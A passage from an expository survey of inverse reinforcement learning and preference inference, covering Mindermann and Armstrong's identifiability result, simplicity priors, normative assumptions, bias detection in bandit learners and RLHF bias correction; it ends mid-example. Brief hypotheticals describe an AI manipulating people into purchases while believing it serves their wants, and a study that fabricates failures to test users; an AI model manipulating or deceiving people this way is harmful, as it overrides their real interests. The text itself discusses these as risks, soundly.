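Suppose every action in the shop is worth between −1 and 1. The AI can lose at most 2 in each of the two situations, so its total regret is at most 4. If it commits to one action in each situation, some reward function makes both actions wrong, and the regret is 4. If it tosses a coin each time, its expected regret is never more than 2. Without assumptions about the planner, the AI can't improve on a coin toss in the worst case. One reviewer of an earlier draft of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper thought that applying this bound to human preferences had taken little work, and that the paper's main contribution was its result about simplicity.

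### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists normally choose among the countless theories that fit any set of data by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this principle does not eliminate the planner that ignores its reward, even though that planner looks contrived. They measure the simplicity of a decomposition by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

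One short instruction recovers a person's policy from the simplest decomposition that fits it, by applying that decomposition's planner to its reward. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. For example, the reward for doing what was done needs only a program that runs the policy and checks whether the action matches. In any programming language that can express these steps briefly, each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant longer than the simplest decomposition, however complicated the person is. Similarly, two minus signs turn any decomposition into its double negative and add almost no length, so comparing simplicity barely helps to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

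The remaining step is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments, that the sensible decomposition is much longer than the degenerate ones because it has to record how large every bias is. For instance, it has to specify that anchoring exists and also why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate decompositions don't need this information because they describe people as making no mistakes or, in the case of the double negative, as making the worst possible choice every time.

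Suppose that, beyond the length of the policy, a degenerate pair takes 100 bits to describe and the sensible pair takes 1,000 because it includes the biases. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so the odds against the sensible pair would be $2^{900}$ to 1. No observation could reduce those odds, since both pairs predict the same behaviour. Armstrong said in a short talk on the result that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which would mean that every decision anyone has ever made was the best one available.

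Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy pair also remains if the planner can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complicated would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a combination of two of them that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the rest.

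### Why watching people in more environments does not help

Researchers already knew that inverse reinforcement learning could not fully determine a reward function. Part of that older ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, doesn't change what the person prefers.

The remaining ambiguity comes from having too few observations. If a perfectly rational person buys the keyboard for $30, it might be worth $31 or $300 to them. If they refuse to buy it at $45, it is worth between $30 and $45 to them, and testing more prices can narrow the range as far as the observer likes. More generally, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments resolves this kind of ambiguity.

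The method works only if the behaviour is optimal. If the observer offered the anchored person every possible price after every possible number, the result would be a complete table of the highest price the person will pay, from $18.75 after 0 to $43.50 after 99. The biased planner and the strange reward both predict this entire table, so the table cannot distinguish them. Each new environment shows more of the person's policy, but the proof already assumes that the observer knows all of it.

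Behaviour is much more informative when the observer already knows one half of the decomposition. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem about an agent whose utility function (a numerical description of its goals, much like a reward function) is known. An observer can work out such an agent's model of the world from how it responds to changes in its environment. If the agent responds perfectly, the observer can recover the relevant causes and effects exactly. But an observer trying to infer a person's goals does not know the utility function.

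### Does the argument prove too much?

One critic objected that the argument would work equally well against physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions, much as an observer combines a planner with a reward. They could instead propose an empty starting point and a single law under which everything happens as it did. The critic asked why, if we can use Occam's razor to reject that theory, we can't also use it to reject the degenerate decompositions.

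Armstrong answers in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that physicists don't need to choose between theories with identical predictions. He imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory to launch a satellite. But two accounts of a person's wants can predict the same behaviour and still lead an AI to do opposite things. One reader suggested the example of a coffee drinker who would rather not need coffee. An AI might correctly infer that drinking it is a kind of mistake. With a different model of human error, the AI might decide that people are making a mistake by not taking heroin, since those who try it go on to behave as though they want it.

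The critic also found a gap in the argument about simplicity. The sensible decomposition could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the person's policy. The degenerate pairs would then all be slightly longer, because each contains the policy, and the shortest way to write the policy would be to write out the sensible decomposition first. Armstrong replied that nobody has found a simple way to get from a person's behaviour to a description of their biases, despite many attempts. This is reasonable evidence that no simple way exists, but it isn't proof, so the critic is right that the conjecture remains open.

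Even if the critic's hypothesis is true, it gives the sensible decomposition only a small advantage over its double negative. A difference of five bits would make the odds 32 to 1, and the advantage could disappear in another programming language. For example, a planner that minimises reward would take less code in a language with a short command for finding the smallest number in a list and a long one for finding the largest.

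A more general weakness is that the results depend on the choice of language. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible decomposition and every alternative takes millions of characters. Their results apply only to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. However, a programmer could design a language that favors the sensible decomposition in this way only by already knowing what the person wants.

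A more practical objection is that the proofs allow planners that no one would believe in. The indifferent planner is barely a planner, since the person would behave the same way whatever they wanted. When Armstrong posted the argument online, one reader replied that he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and argued that this was enough to reject any theory on which he wanted the opposite of what he did. Armstrong agreed that a few bits of information would eliminate the degenerate pairs. He doubted that this would help much, because many other wrong decompositions would remain, and excluding them one by one would amount to writing out the right answer by hand.

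The keyboard example supports Armstrong here. Both surviving explanations describe someone who mostly pursues what they want, so a rule against contrary or indifferent planners would rule out neither.

### Preferring the reward at which the person looks most capable

Another of Armstrong's readers suggested requiring the planner to be much better than chance at earning the reward, but noticed that this tends to pick out things people pursue as a means to something else. For example, someone who works hard for money is very effective at getting it, but may want it only for what it buys. Another reader raised the worse possibility that human actions are, for reasons nobody yet understands, making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. An AI that assumed people were good at getting what they want might then conclude that they want that future.

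Vanessa Kosoy develops a more careful version of the idea in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), and argues that behaviour can reveal what a capable agent wants. If the observer already knows what the agent believes about the world, the score for each candidate reward is roughly

$$\text{score}(R) = \begin{pmatrix}\text{length of the shortest program}\\ \text{that earns as much } R \text{ as the agent}\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}\text{length of the shortest}\\ \text{description of } R\end{pmatrix}.$$

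A reward scores high when it is easy to describe but hard to earn as well as the agent does. Suppose it takes 100,000 bits to write a program that plays chess as well as a certain grandmaster, and 1,000 bits to describe the rules and the aim of winning. Then "wants to win" scores 99,000. "Wants to make exactly the moves the grandmaster makes" scores about 0, because that goal takes as many bits to describe as the play itself. Zero reward also scores about 0, since even the shortest program earns as much of it as the grandmaster. "Wants to lose" scores about −1,000, because a trivial program can lose at least as often.

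The score therefore rejects all the degenerate decompositions, including the double negatives that simplicity could hardly rule out. It can do so because it assumes, as simplicity does not, that agents are good at getting what they want. It matters that this assumption distinguishes pursuing an outcome from avoiding it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure that gives someone who avoids an outcome as effectively as possible the same score as someone who pursues it. Such a measure could show that winning matters to the grandmaster, but not whether the grandmaster wants to win or to lose.

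Kosoy's score is less useful for recognising bias. The smoker who wishes to quit is much better at getting cigarettes than at giving them up, so the score would be higher for a desire to smoke than for a desire to quit. In the keyboard example, both explanations would score close to zero, because neither reward takes much skill to earn.

Kosoy conjectured that the behaviour of an ideally capable agent would almost uniquely determine what it wants, but later added a note that the conjecture is false as stated and that other versions might be true. Kosoy also points out that the inference may be exact only for agents so capable that an AI couldn't improve on what they do. For anyone less capable, errors in inferring what they want could cancel out the benefit of the AI's better planning.

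Measures of capability can also depend on the choice of programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that an earlier measure of general intelligence is entirely subjective for this reason. Kosoy's general measure of agency improves on this because it changes only by a constant between languages, but the version for inferring wants is less stable.

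### Normative assumptions

To separate bias from preference, an observer needs a belief that observing behaviour can't supply, about which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a *normative assumption*. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what *is* can establish what *ought* to be without a further premise. The rocket example relied on the normative assumption that pilots are unlikely to enjoy shuffling only after a bad approach.

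Access to the person's thoughts would help, but it wouldn't remove the need for assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice decides to call, and two opposite preferences could explain her decision. She may want Bob's money and think she will probably win because the odds favor her. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he has bet so confidently.

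If an observer could read Alice's reasoning as a computer program, one version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it were above 50%, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it were *below* 50%. Reading the program would settle the matter only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning, and brains have no such labels.

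Armstrong also describes a simple machine whose preferences can't be determined even from its complete program. The machine presses one button repeatedly. If an outsider presses a switch, it changes to a second button, and another press of the switch changes it back. The machine may want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides its preference. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch lets it do so. Or it may always want to press whichever button it is pressing, in which case the switch changes what it wants. The same question arises when people buy a product after seeing an advertisement. An AI that always chose the third interpretation could manipulate people into buying things and conclude that it was giving them what they wanted.

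Armstrong's main suggestion for a normative assumption is to treat people's shared judgements of one another as broadly correct. The proofs apply to human observers as well as to AI, so people must rely on assumptions of their own to interpret one another as successfully as they do. Since they largely agree about who is being irrational, they must share many of those assumptions. Most people would say that someone who pays $41 for a keyboard because of their social security number has made a mistake, and few would call it an unusual taste. Armstrong suspects that evolution gave people similar mental machinery for judging one another, and that they use much of it to judge themselves.

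This seems a sensible place to start, and it separates the two explanations of the keyboard offers, which neither simplicity nor capability could do. It is still an assumption, because people could agree with one another and be wrong. People also don't always agree. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An AI would have to decide whose judgement to use, and whether to ask people before or after they hear such an argument.

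The shared assumptions are also hard to write down, even though judging that a friend is being unreasonable feels easy. Recognising a face feels easy too, and programmers spent decades trying to get computers to do it. An AI could instead learn to make these judgements from what people say about their own and other people's mistakes, including whether they still endorse a choice on reflection. But saying "that was a mistake" is also an action, so the proofs cover it too. A person might say it out of politeness or embarrassment, or because the last person they spoke to persuaded them. Before the AI can use the remark as evidence, it has to assume that people usually mean what they say and know themselves well enough to be right.

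## Proofs of what assumptions and interventions add

Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem places no restrictions on the planner. Observers usually do make assumptions about how people plan, and later proofs show what observers can recover under particular assumptions. Some of these proofs concern people who are still learning what they like, and others concern people who misjudge how things will turn out.

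### A person who is still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of a film recommender whose user tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The user learns how enjoyable each film was, but the recommender observes only which films the user chose. If the recommender treated every early choice as a settled preference, it would keep suggesting genres the user had tried and disliked.

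The recommender therefore has to assume something about how the user learns. One option is to limit the user's regret, meaning the total enjoyment lost by not choosing the best genre $a^*$ every time. A learner is *no-regret* if, after $T$ choices,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(a^*) - R(a_t)\big) \le f(T),$$

where $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The name is a little misleading. A no-regret learner can go on making mistakes forever, provided they become rare enough.

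Under this assumption, a simple method finds the best option. At each step, the observer guesses that the person's latest choice is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Suppose a thriller is worth 1 to the user, a comedy 0.6 and a horror film 0, and over 100 evenings the user watches 5 horror films, then 10 comedies, then 85 thrillers. The user's regret is $5 \times 1 + 10 \times 0.4 = 9$. A recommender using this method always picks the previous evening's genre, so it repeats each of the user's mistakes one evening late. It also has to guess blindly on the first evening and can lose at most 1 by doing so. Its total loss is therefore at most $1 + 9 = 10$, or 0.1 per evening. In general, the loss is at most $1 + f(T)$. If the best choice depends on the situation, such as who else is watching, the observer copies the latest choice made in the same situation. With $|S|$ situations there are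 up to $|S|$ blind guesses, and the bound becomes $|S| + f(T)$.

This guess has the same form as the "reward for doing what was done" in the keyboard example, under which every mistake the person made counted as correct. It works here only because the assumption guarantees that mistakes become rare, so the observer does not have to recognise any particular choice as a mistake.

The full reward function still cannot be inferred. A user who watches a thriller every evening from the start may enjoy all genres equally or enjoy only thrillers, and has low regret either way. Any guess about the other genres must be far wrong in at least one of these cases, and later evenings will not correct it, so the total error can grow in proportion to $T$. This matters when circumstances change. If the service loses its thrillers, the recommender has no basis for choosing what to offer instead.

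Economists have found the same limit when studying advertisers who bid for space beside search results. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) proposed inferring what a click is worth to an advertiser by assuming only that the advertiser has low regret. Suppose that higher bids would have brought an advertiser 10 more clicks a day for an extra €20. If a click is worth €2, the advertiser lost nothing by bidding low. If it is worth €5, the advertiser lost €30 a day. The bids therefore fit either a low value with small losses or a high value with large ones. Because an analyst rarely knows how low an advertiser's regret is, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) treats value and regret as two unknowns and recovers the set of pairs that fit the bids instead of a single value.

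### Mistakes that reveal preferences

An observer can learn more from a person who never stops choosing worse options some of the time. The film paper's other model is a learner whose estimates of the rewards gradually become correct, and who makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on those estimates. Since this person gives every option some chance, the long-run frequencies show how the options compare:

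$$R(a) - R(b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{\text{frequency of } a}{\text{frequency of } b}.$$

If the user ends up choosing thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and horror 10%, and $\beta$ is 2, then thrillers are worth about 0.63 more than comedies, and comedies about 0.35 more than horror. If $\beta$ is 1, both gaps are twice as large, so the observer has to know $\beta$ to recover their size. The choices also don't determine the sum of the rewards, so the observer has to fix it.

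The proof shows that the observer's average error shrinks to zero as the person learns. If the errors in the person's own estimates add up to about $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's add up to slightly more, about $\sqrt{T \log T}$. However, the guarantee applies only after the person has tried every option, and it is weak when some option is very rare. Like the Boltzmann model, the guarantee does not cover recurring bias.

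Two conjectures would improve on this result. They measure error by how far the choice probabilities implied by the observer's guess are from those the person would have after learning everything, using a standard measure called KL divergence. With $|A|$ options and a single situation, the conjecture is that some method keeps the total error within a constant multiple of

$$\beta\sqrt{|A|\,T}.$$

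With several situations, the conjectured bound is $\beta\sqrt{T}$ times a polynomial in the numbers of situations and options. Neither bound gets worse when an option is rare, and either would guarantee that the observer finds the best option. As stated, neither depends on how fast the person learns. But some such dependence seems unavoidable, because an observer can't infer a preference from the choices of someone who hasn't yet discovered it.

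An observer who knows exactly how the person explores can do better still. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, studied people or programs that drop an option once they are statistically confident it is worse than another. Such a learner drops a much worse option quickly and a slightly worse one much later, so the observer can work out how much worse every option is from the timing of a single learner's actions.

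This requires an exploration rule that responds to what the learner finds. A user could instead pick genres at random for a fixed number of evenings and then stay with whichever seemed best. That user would also have low regret, but the recommender could infer only which genre seemed best. Guo and colleagues also proved that, under any exploration rule, if a person tries an inferior option $n$ times on average, the observer's worst-case error about its value is at least $1/(16\sqrt{n})$. Halving that minimum requires four times as many tries of the inferior option, which leaves the person worse off.

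### A person who misperceives results

All of these learners see outcomes correctly. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied learners who misperceive them. Their model is a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which a person repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns only about the option chosen.

Suppose someone who wants accurate forecasts opens one of two weather apps each morning. One app's forecasts are right 50% of the time and the other's 80%. The person chooses by *Thompson sampling*, which means they draw a plausible accuracy for each app at random from their current beliefs and open the app with the higher draw. For all they know, an app they have hardly used might be very accurate, so it sometimes gets the higher draw, and this is how they explore.

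A person with a *static bias* registers a success as a success with probability $u$, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability $v$, whatever they believed beforehand. An option with true success rate $m$ then appears to succeed at the rate

$$um + v(1-m).$$

Let $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.2$, so that the person overlooks one correct forecast in ten and excuses one wrong forecast in five. The apparent accuracies are

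$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.55 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76.$$

Now imagine an unbiased person whose two apps really are right 55% and 76% of the time. If both people start with the same beliefs, they have the same probability of opening each app on the first morning. Whichever app they open, both are equally likely to register a correct forecast, so their beliefs on the second morning follow the same distribution, and so on. Biechy and colleagues use this argument to prove that any sequence of choices, however long, is equally probable for both people. An observer who sees only the choices therefore can't do better than chance at telling which person is biased. As expected, standard classifiers that the team trained on thousands of simulated histories were only 50% accurate.

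The ambiguity here comes from a different source than in Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. The weather observer already knows what the person wants and how the person chooses, but not how accurate the apps are. That kind of ignorance is often easy to fix, and here the observer could start by checking the weather. In the simulations, an observer who also saw the true outcomes learned which users were biased.

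Even without the weather records, the observer can often tell which app serves the person better, because the apparent success rate equals $v + (u - v)m$, which rises with $m$ whenever $u$ exceeds $v$. In the example, the bias shrinks the gap between the apps from 30 percentage points to 21, but the better app still looks better. The observer can't determine the bias or the true size of the gap from the choices alone.

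If $v$ exceeds $u$, the order reverses. With $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.8$, the 50% app appears to be right 55% of the time and the 80% app only 40%. This person will tend to settle on the worse app, and will look exactly like an unbiased person who has chosen the better one. To rule this out, the observer has to assume that a success is more likely to look like a success than a failure is. That assumption is mild for weather forecasts, but it would be riskier for a gambler who remembers near misses as wins.

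### Forcing failures to expose confirmation bias

Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, works differently because it depends on the person's beliefs. In this model, the person always registers a correct forecast, but registers a wrong one with probability at most

$$C\,(1 - \text{current belief in the app})^p, \qquad p > 1.$$

With $C = 1$ and $p = 2$, someone who thinks an app is right half the time notices at most 25% of its wrong forecasts, while someone who thinks it is right 90% of the time notices at most 1%. Each wrong forecast they don't notice counts as a success, which strengthens their belief in the app and makes them less likely to notice the next one.

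Biechy and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions on the starting beliefs, this person has some chance of staying with an inferior option forever. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users got stuck with an option that succeeded only half the time. In another, biased users had 17 times the regret of unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds.

This undermines the guarantee for copying the latest choice, because a trapped person's regret grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the bound $1 + f(T)$. The recommender would settle on the same inferior option as the user and grow more confident in it as the user does.

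The same stubbornness makes the bias detectable. Suppose the observer can make an app's forecasts wrong for a while. An unbiased person will lose faith in it, whereas a person with strong confirmation bias will excuse the errors and keep using it. One of the paper's simulations starts with a belief equivalent to having seen 5 successes and 1 failure, an expected success rate of $5/6$, or 83%. After 16 forced failures, the unbiased person's estimate is

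$$\frac{5}{5 + 1 + 16} \approx 23\%,$$

while a person who excused every failure and counted it as a success now has an estimate of

$$\frac{5 + 16}{5 + 1 + 16} \approx 95\%.$$

The other options in the simulation start at 33% and 38%. The unbiased person will probably switch and the biased person almost certainly won't, so an observer can tell them apart by their next choice.

The proof covers people who are confident enough in the option at the start, and guarantees an error rate of at most 10% after 260 forced failures in this setting. The simulations needed far fewer. They reached 95% accuracy after 16 rounds when the observer compelled the person to keep using the option, and after 27 rounds when the person could leave at any time and the observer spoiled the option only when the person chose it.

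Those figures are for an extreme bias. With the simulated values $C = 0.01$ and $p = 2$, a person who starts at 83% notices about one failure in 3,600. The test also worked well with a weaker bias, taking 18 and 34 rounds when the person initially noticed about one failure in twelve. But when the person noticed one in nine, the version that let people leave had not reached the target accuracy after 600 rounds. People with a bias that mild often give up on the failing option, just as unbiased people do.

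Forced failures can be useless for detecting a static bias. If $v = 0$, the person never mistakes a failure for a success, and the bias consists entirely of overlooking successes. Biased and unbiased people then see a forced failure the same way, so their choices remain identical throughout the test. If $v$ is above zero, their choices do diverge, but perhaps not by much. With $v = 0.2$, the biased person would mistake about 3 of 16 forced failures for successes, and their estimate would fall to around 37% rather than 23%. The proof does not establish how long an observer would need to detect such a difference.

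It is also unknown which interventions would best identify a static bias when $v$ is above zero, and whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from choices alone, without forcing any failures. Biechy and colleagues suggest that watching many people who use the same apps might reveal how accurate the apps are, so only a few ambiguous users would need testing. They add that this fails if the apps' accuracy can vary between users without restriction.

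A more basic limitation is that the test compares only two explanations. Someone may keep opening a failing weather app because they like its maps, or out of habit, or because it has been reliable for years and they expect it to recover. All three people would fail the test, although none has confirmation bias and the one who likes the maps is acting on a real preference. The paper states that its guarantees hold only within the assumed models, and lists habits, changing goals and strategic behaviour among the things those models leave out.

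### What the test costs the person tested

Sixteen failures in a row would make most people angry, and many would stop using the product before the test ended. In the simulations, even unbiased users experienced about 16 failures each in the compulsory version. They experienced about 10 in the version that let people leave, because they soon went elsewhere. The test shows the observer who is biased, but it doesn't make anyone less biased or give anyone a better forecast.

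The test also involves deception, and a false forecast can leave someone stranded in a storm. Biechy and colleagues say that observers should never fabricate outcomes in practice, and should run tests with consent, in low-stakes settings, using counter-evidence that people can verify.

However, a person who has consented knows that some of the failures are staged, so they have a good reason to ignore them and would then look biased. An assistant could avoid this problem by showing the person the app's true record over the past month and seeing whether they switch, much as Armstrong's AI could tell the pilot how often the rocket fails. This is slower and gives the observer less control, but the true record is useful even to a person who turns out to be unbiased.

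Even informative data help only if the observer can use them. The team gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the record of choices and forced failures. Its confidence scores separated biased from unbiased users fairly well, but its yes-or-no answers were right at most 68% of the time.

### Decisions under uncertainty

Some everyday decisions reveal preferences without staged failures. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Laidlaw and Russell consider an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If a needless treatment has a loss of $c$ and a missed heart attack has a loss of $1 - c$, treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least $c$ minimizes expected loss. A doctor who starts treating at a probability of 10% is acting as though a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

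Clear cases say nothing about $c$, since every doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and sends home one who certainly isn't. The informative cases are those near the doctor's threshold. To estimate $c$ to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at most $\delta$ of missing by more, it is enough to observe

$$\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how densely cases fall around the threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then $p_c = 1$, and 74 decisions locate the threshold to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738.

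The method can also handle some systematic errors. A busy doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, the same formula applies to the probabilities given those two measurements. If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor ignores, they may still be able to infer this from the decisions, because the doctor will treat patients alike when they differ only in an ignored measurement, such as a heart tracing. Recovering $c$ then requires more decisions and a further technical condition.

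This depends on the assumption that the doctor uses the chosen information as well as anyone could. Without it, a familiar ambiguity returns. A doctor who starts treating at a true probability of 10% may have a threshold of 10%, or may have a threshold of 20% and believe that every such patient's risk is twice its true value. Laidlaw and Russell show that assuming only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible would not identify $c$, however many decisions the observer sees.

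### Recovering preferences and beliefs together

Economists have studied when they can separate what people want from what they believe. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, choice probabilities reveal only differences in long-run value, which combines an action's immediate reward with everything expected to follow. If a commuter usually waits for the bus, waiting has the higher long-run value, but that could be because the commuter enjoys sitting at the stop or because they want to get to work.

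To recover the rewards themselves, economists usually assume that they know how heavily people discount the future and that people's beliefs about what will happen are correct (*rational expectations*). They also need an *anchor*, an action in each situation whose reward they take as known. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, for example, the anchor was quitting, which was assumed to give a reader zero reward from then on. With these assumptions, the choice probabilities determine every remaining reward exactly. If the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly but can mispredict what people would do if circumstances changed.

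Watching the same person in a second environment can replace the anchor. A 2021 proof that Rawat and Rust cite shows that an observer can identify the rewards up to a constant if the consequences of actions differ enough between the two environments. The proof assumes that the observer knows the person's planner, which the observer of the keyboard buyer did not.

Researchers can also assume what people want and infer what they believe. A professional tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so researchers assigned a value of 1 to a win and 0 to a loss, then used players' choices of where to serve to infer what they believed about their chances.

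Recovering wants and beliefs together is harder, but sometimes possible. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a method for competing firms that relies on a factor affecting only a rival's profits. This factor can influence a firm's decisions only through what the firm expects the rival to do. If researchers also know the firm's beliefs at two values of the factor, they can recover its beliefs and payoffs everywhere else. An application found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs about its competitor were biased. Assuming that those beliefs were correct made competition seem less important than it was. For a single decision-maker with a fixed deadline, it can be enough to assume that payoffs and how the world works stay the same as the deadline approaches.

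Even asking people to bet on their beliefs may not separate what they believe from what they value. A football fan may bet on the home team to lose because they expect a defeat, or because they would value the money more as consolation. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) shows that one additional observation can reveal whether a person's reported belief differs from their real one, and in which direction, but not what the real belief is. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) shows that having people make separate choices for each possible outcome is usually enough to recover their beliefs in full.

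The main results depend on the following assumptions and data.

| Assumption | Data needed | What the observer recovers |
|---|---|---|
| The person has low regret | Actions | The best option, but not how the others compare |
| An advertiser has low regret, of unknown size | Bids and the auction's rules | A set of possible pairs of value and regret |
| The person's choices become Boltzmann-rational, with known $\beta$ | Actions, including some of every option | The reward function, up to a constant |
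| The person explores by a known rule that responds to results | Actions during exploration | How much worse each option is than the best |
| The person has a static bias and the true success rates are unknown | Actions | Not the bias, but the best option if $u > v$ |
| The person is either unbiased or has strong confirmation bias, and starts out confident | Actions during or after a run of forced failures | Whether the person is biased |
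| The person makes the best use of the information they consider | Decisions in uncertain cases, with the true probabilities | The relative cost of two kinds of mistake |
| The person has correct beliefs, a known discount factor and a known reward for one action in each situation | Actions and their consequences | The reward function |
| One factor affects only a rival's payoff | Firms' decisions, plus beliefs at two values of that factor | Payoffs and beliefs |

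## Tests of reward inference on simulated and biased decision-makers

The proofs show what an observer can recover when its assumptions about a person hold. In practice, those assumptions are usually at least slightly wrong, and researchers have measured how much this matters by simulating people. Because the researchers chose the simulated person's reward function, they can score an observer's guess against it.

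Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why they used simulated people instead of volunteers. Experimenters can't choose a volunteer's biases, and people have a mixture of them, including some that nobody has yet described. Experimenters also can't directly observe what a volunteer wants. If they ask, they have to interpret the reply, and a wrong assumption about bias would then distort both the inferred preferences and the preferences they are checked against. Simulation avoids both problems, but simulated people have only the biases their author gave them. A high score therefore shows that a method works on these simulated people, but not whether real people resemble them.

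### Treating every deviation as noise

The simplest observer uses the Boltzmann model and has to choose only $\beta$. Many researchers set it to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues compared this default with a value fitted to each person. Their simulated people moved around a grid of coloured squares and preferred some colours to others. To fit $\beta$, the researchers gave each person four known reward functions to pursue and collected five pieces of feedback on each. The observer then used five more pieces of feedback to choose among 1,000 candidate rewards.

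When people were very noisy, the fitted value worked much better than the default and almost as well as the true one. Overestimating $\beta$ also did far more harm than underestimating it. To see why, suppose a person prefers route A to route B by 1 point, and the observer thinks the opposite preference equally likely. After watching some choices, the observer's odds in favour of the truth are

$$e^{\hat\beta\,(\text{choices of A} - \text{choices of B})},$$

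where $\hat\beta$ is the assumed value. A person whose true $\beta$ is 0.5 chooses B at least three times out of five about 28% of the time. After three choices of B and two of A, an observer who correctly assumes 0.5 gives the truth a probability of 38%, while one who assumes 5 gives it 0.7%. Now reverse the error. A person whose true $\beta$ is 5 will almost always choose A five times, and an observer who assumes 0.5 is still 92% sure of the right answer. Too low a $\beta$ costs the observer some confidence, whereas too high a $\beta$ can make it nearly certain of something false.

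Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with biases that the observer did not know about. Fitting $\beta$ helped when people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not when they overestimated their chances of a good outcome. The best-fitting $\beta$ for these optimists changed from one reward function to another, so a value calibrated on one task was wrong for the next. When the optimism was strong, the Boltzmann model could not closely reproduce their behaviour under any reward function. The model matched the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people well, but it did so about equally well under every reward function, so the close fit did little to show which reward they were pursuing.

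The value of $\beta$ also affects which questions an observer should ask. A demonstration is a choice among many possible routes, and it is very informative when the person chooses carefully. A noisy person may take any of many routes that reveal little, so asking them to compare two well-chosen routes works better. The researchers tested this with seven volunteers, using slippery controls that made demonstrations difficult. Fitting $\beta$ improved what the observer learned from demonstrations but made little difference to comparisons, which the volunteers answered almost perfectly. The sample is tiny, and the method requires people to pursue an assigned goal for a while, which is much easier to arrange in a grid game than in daily life.

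A single $\beta$ per person can't offset a bias that affects only some answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* therefore gives every answer its own $\beta$. It deals with language model training in which people compare two responses and a program learns to score responses from those comparisons. A typical question describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first.

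Suppose four people answer and three give the biased response. With any fixed $\beta$, the scores that fit best put the biased response ahead by $\ln 3/\beta$. Changing $\beta$ alters the size of this lead but never reverses it. If the biased answers have a lower value, $\beta_b$, than the correct one, $\beta_c$, the correct response comes out ahead once

$$\beta_c > 3\beta_b.$$

The researchers had a second language model estimate how likely each chosen response was to reflect a bias, and lowered $\beta$ accordingly. They simulated the human choices, with the biased response chosen three times out of four. On 2,900 test questions, a model trained with $\beta = 1$ gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time. The model trained with the adjusted $\beta$ did so 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the same model before this training.

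These gains came largely from the judge. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for four kinds on which it was close to guessing. The judge supplies the normative assumption here, which is fairly safe for the Linda problem because the question has a right answer. The researchers acknowledge that overruling what people say they prefer risks paternalism. That risk would be greater for questions of taste, on which the experiment offers no evidence.

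### Modelling particular biases

Another approach is to write the suspected bias into the observer's model of planning. Evans and colleagues did this in 2015 for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first short delay and more gradually after that. In their model, a reward $u$ that is $d$ steps away counts as

$$\frac{u}{1 + kd},$$

where $k$ sets how impatient the person is.

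Their diner Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café and ends up eating donuts, shows how this works. For illustration, let $k = 1$, and let the café be worth 10 to Alice and a donut 4. The café is nine minutes from her starting point. After four minutes, she reaches a turning that leads to a donut shop one minute away.

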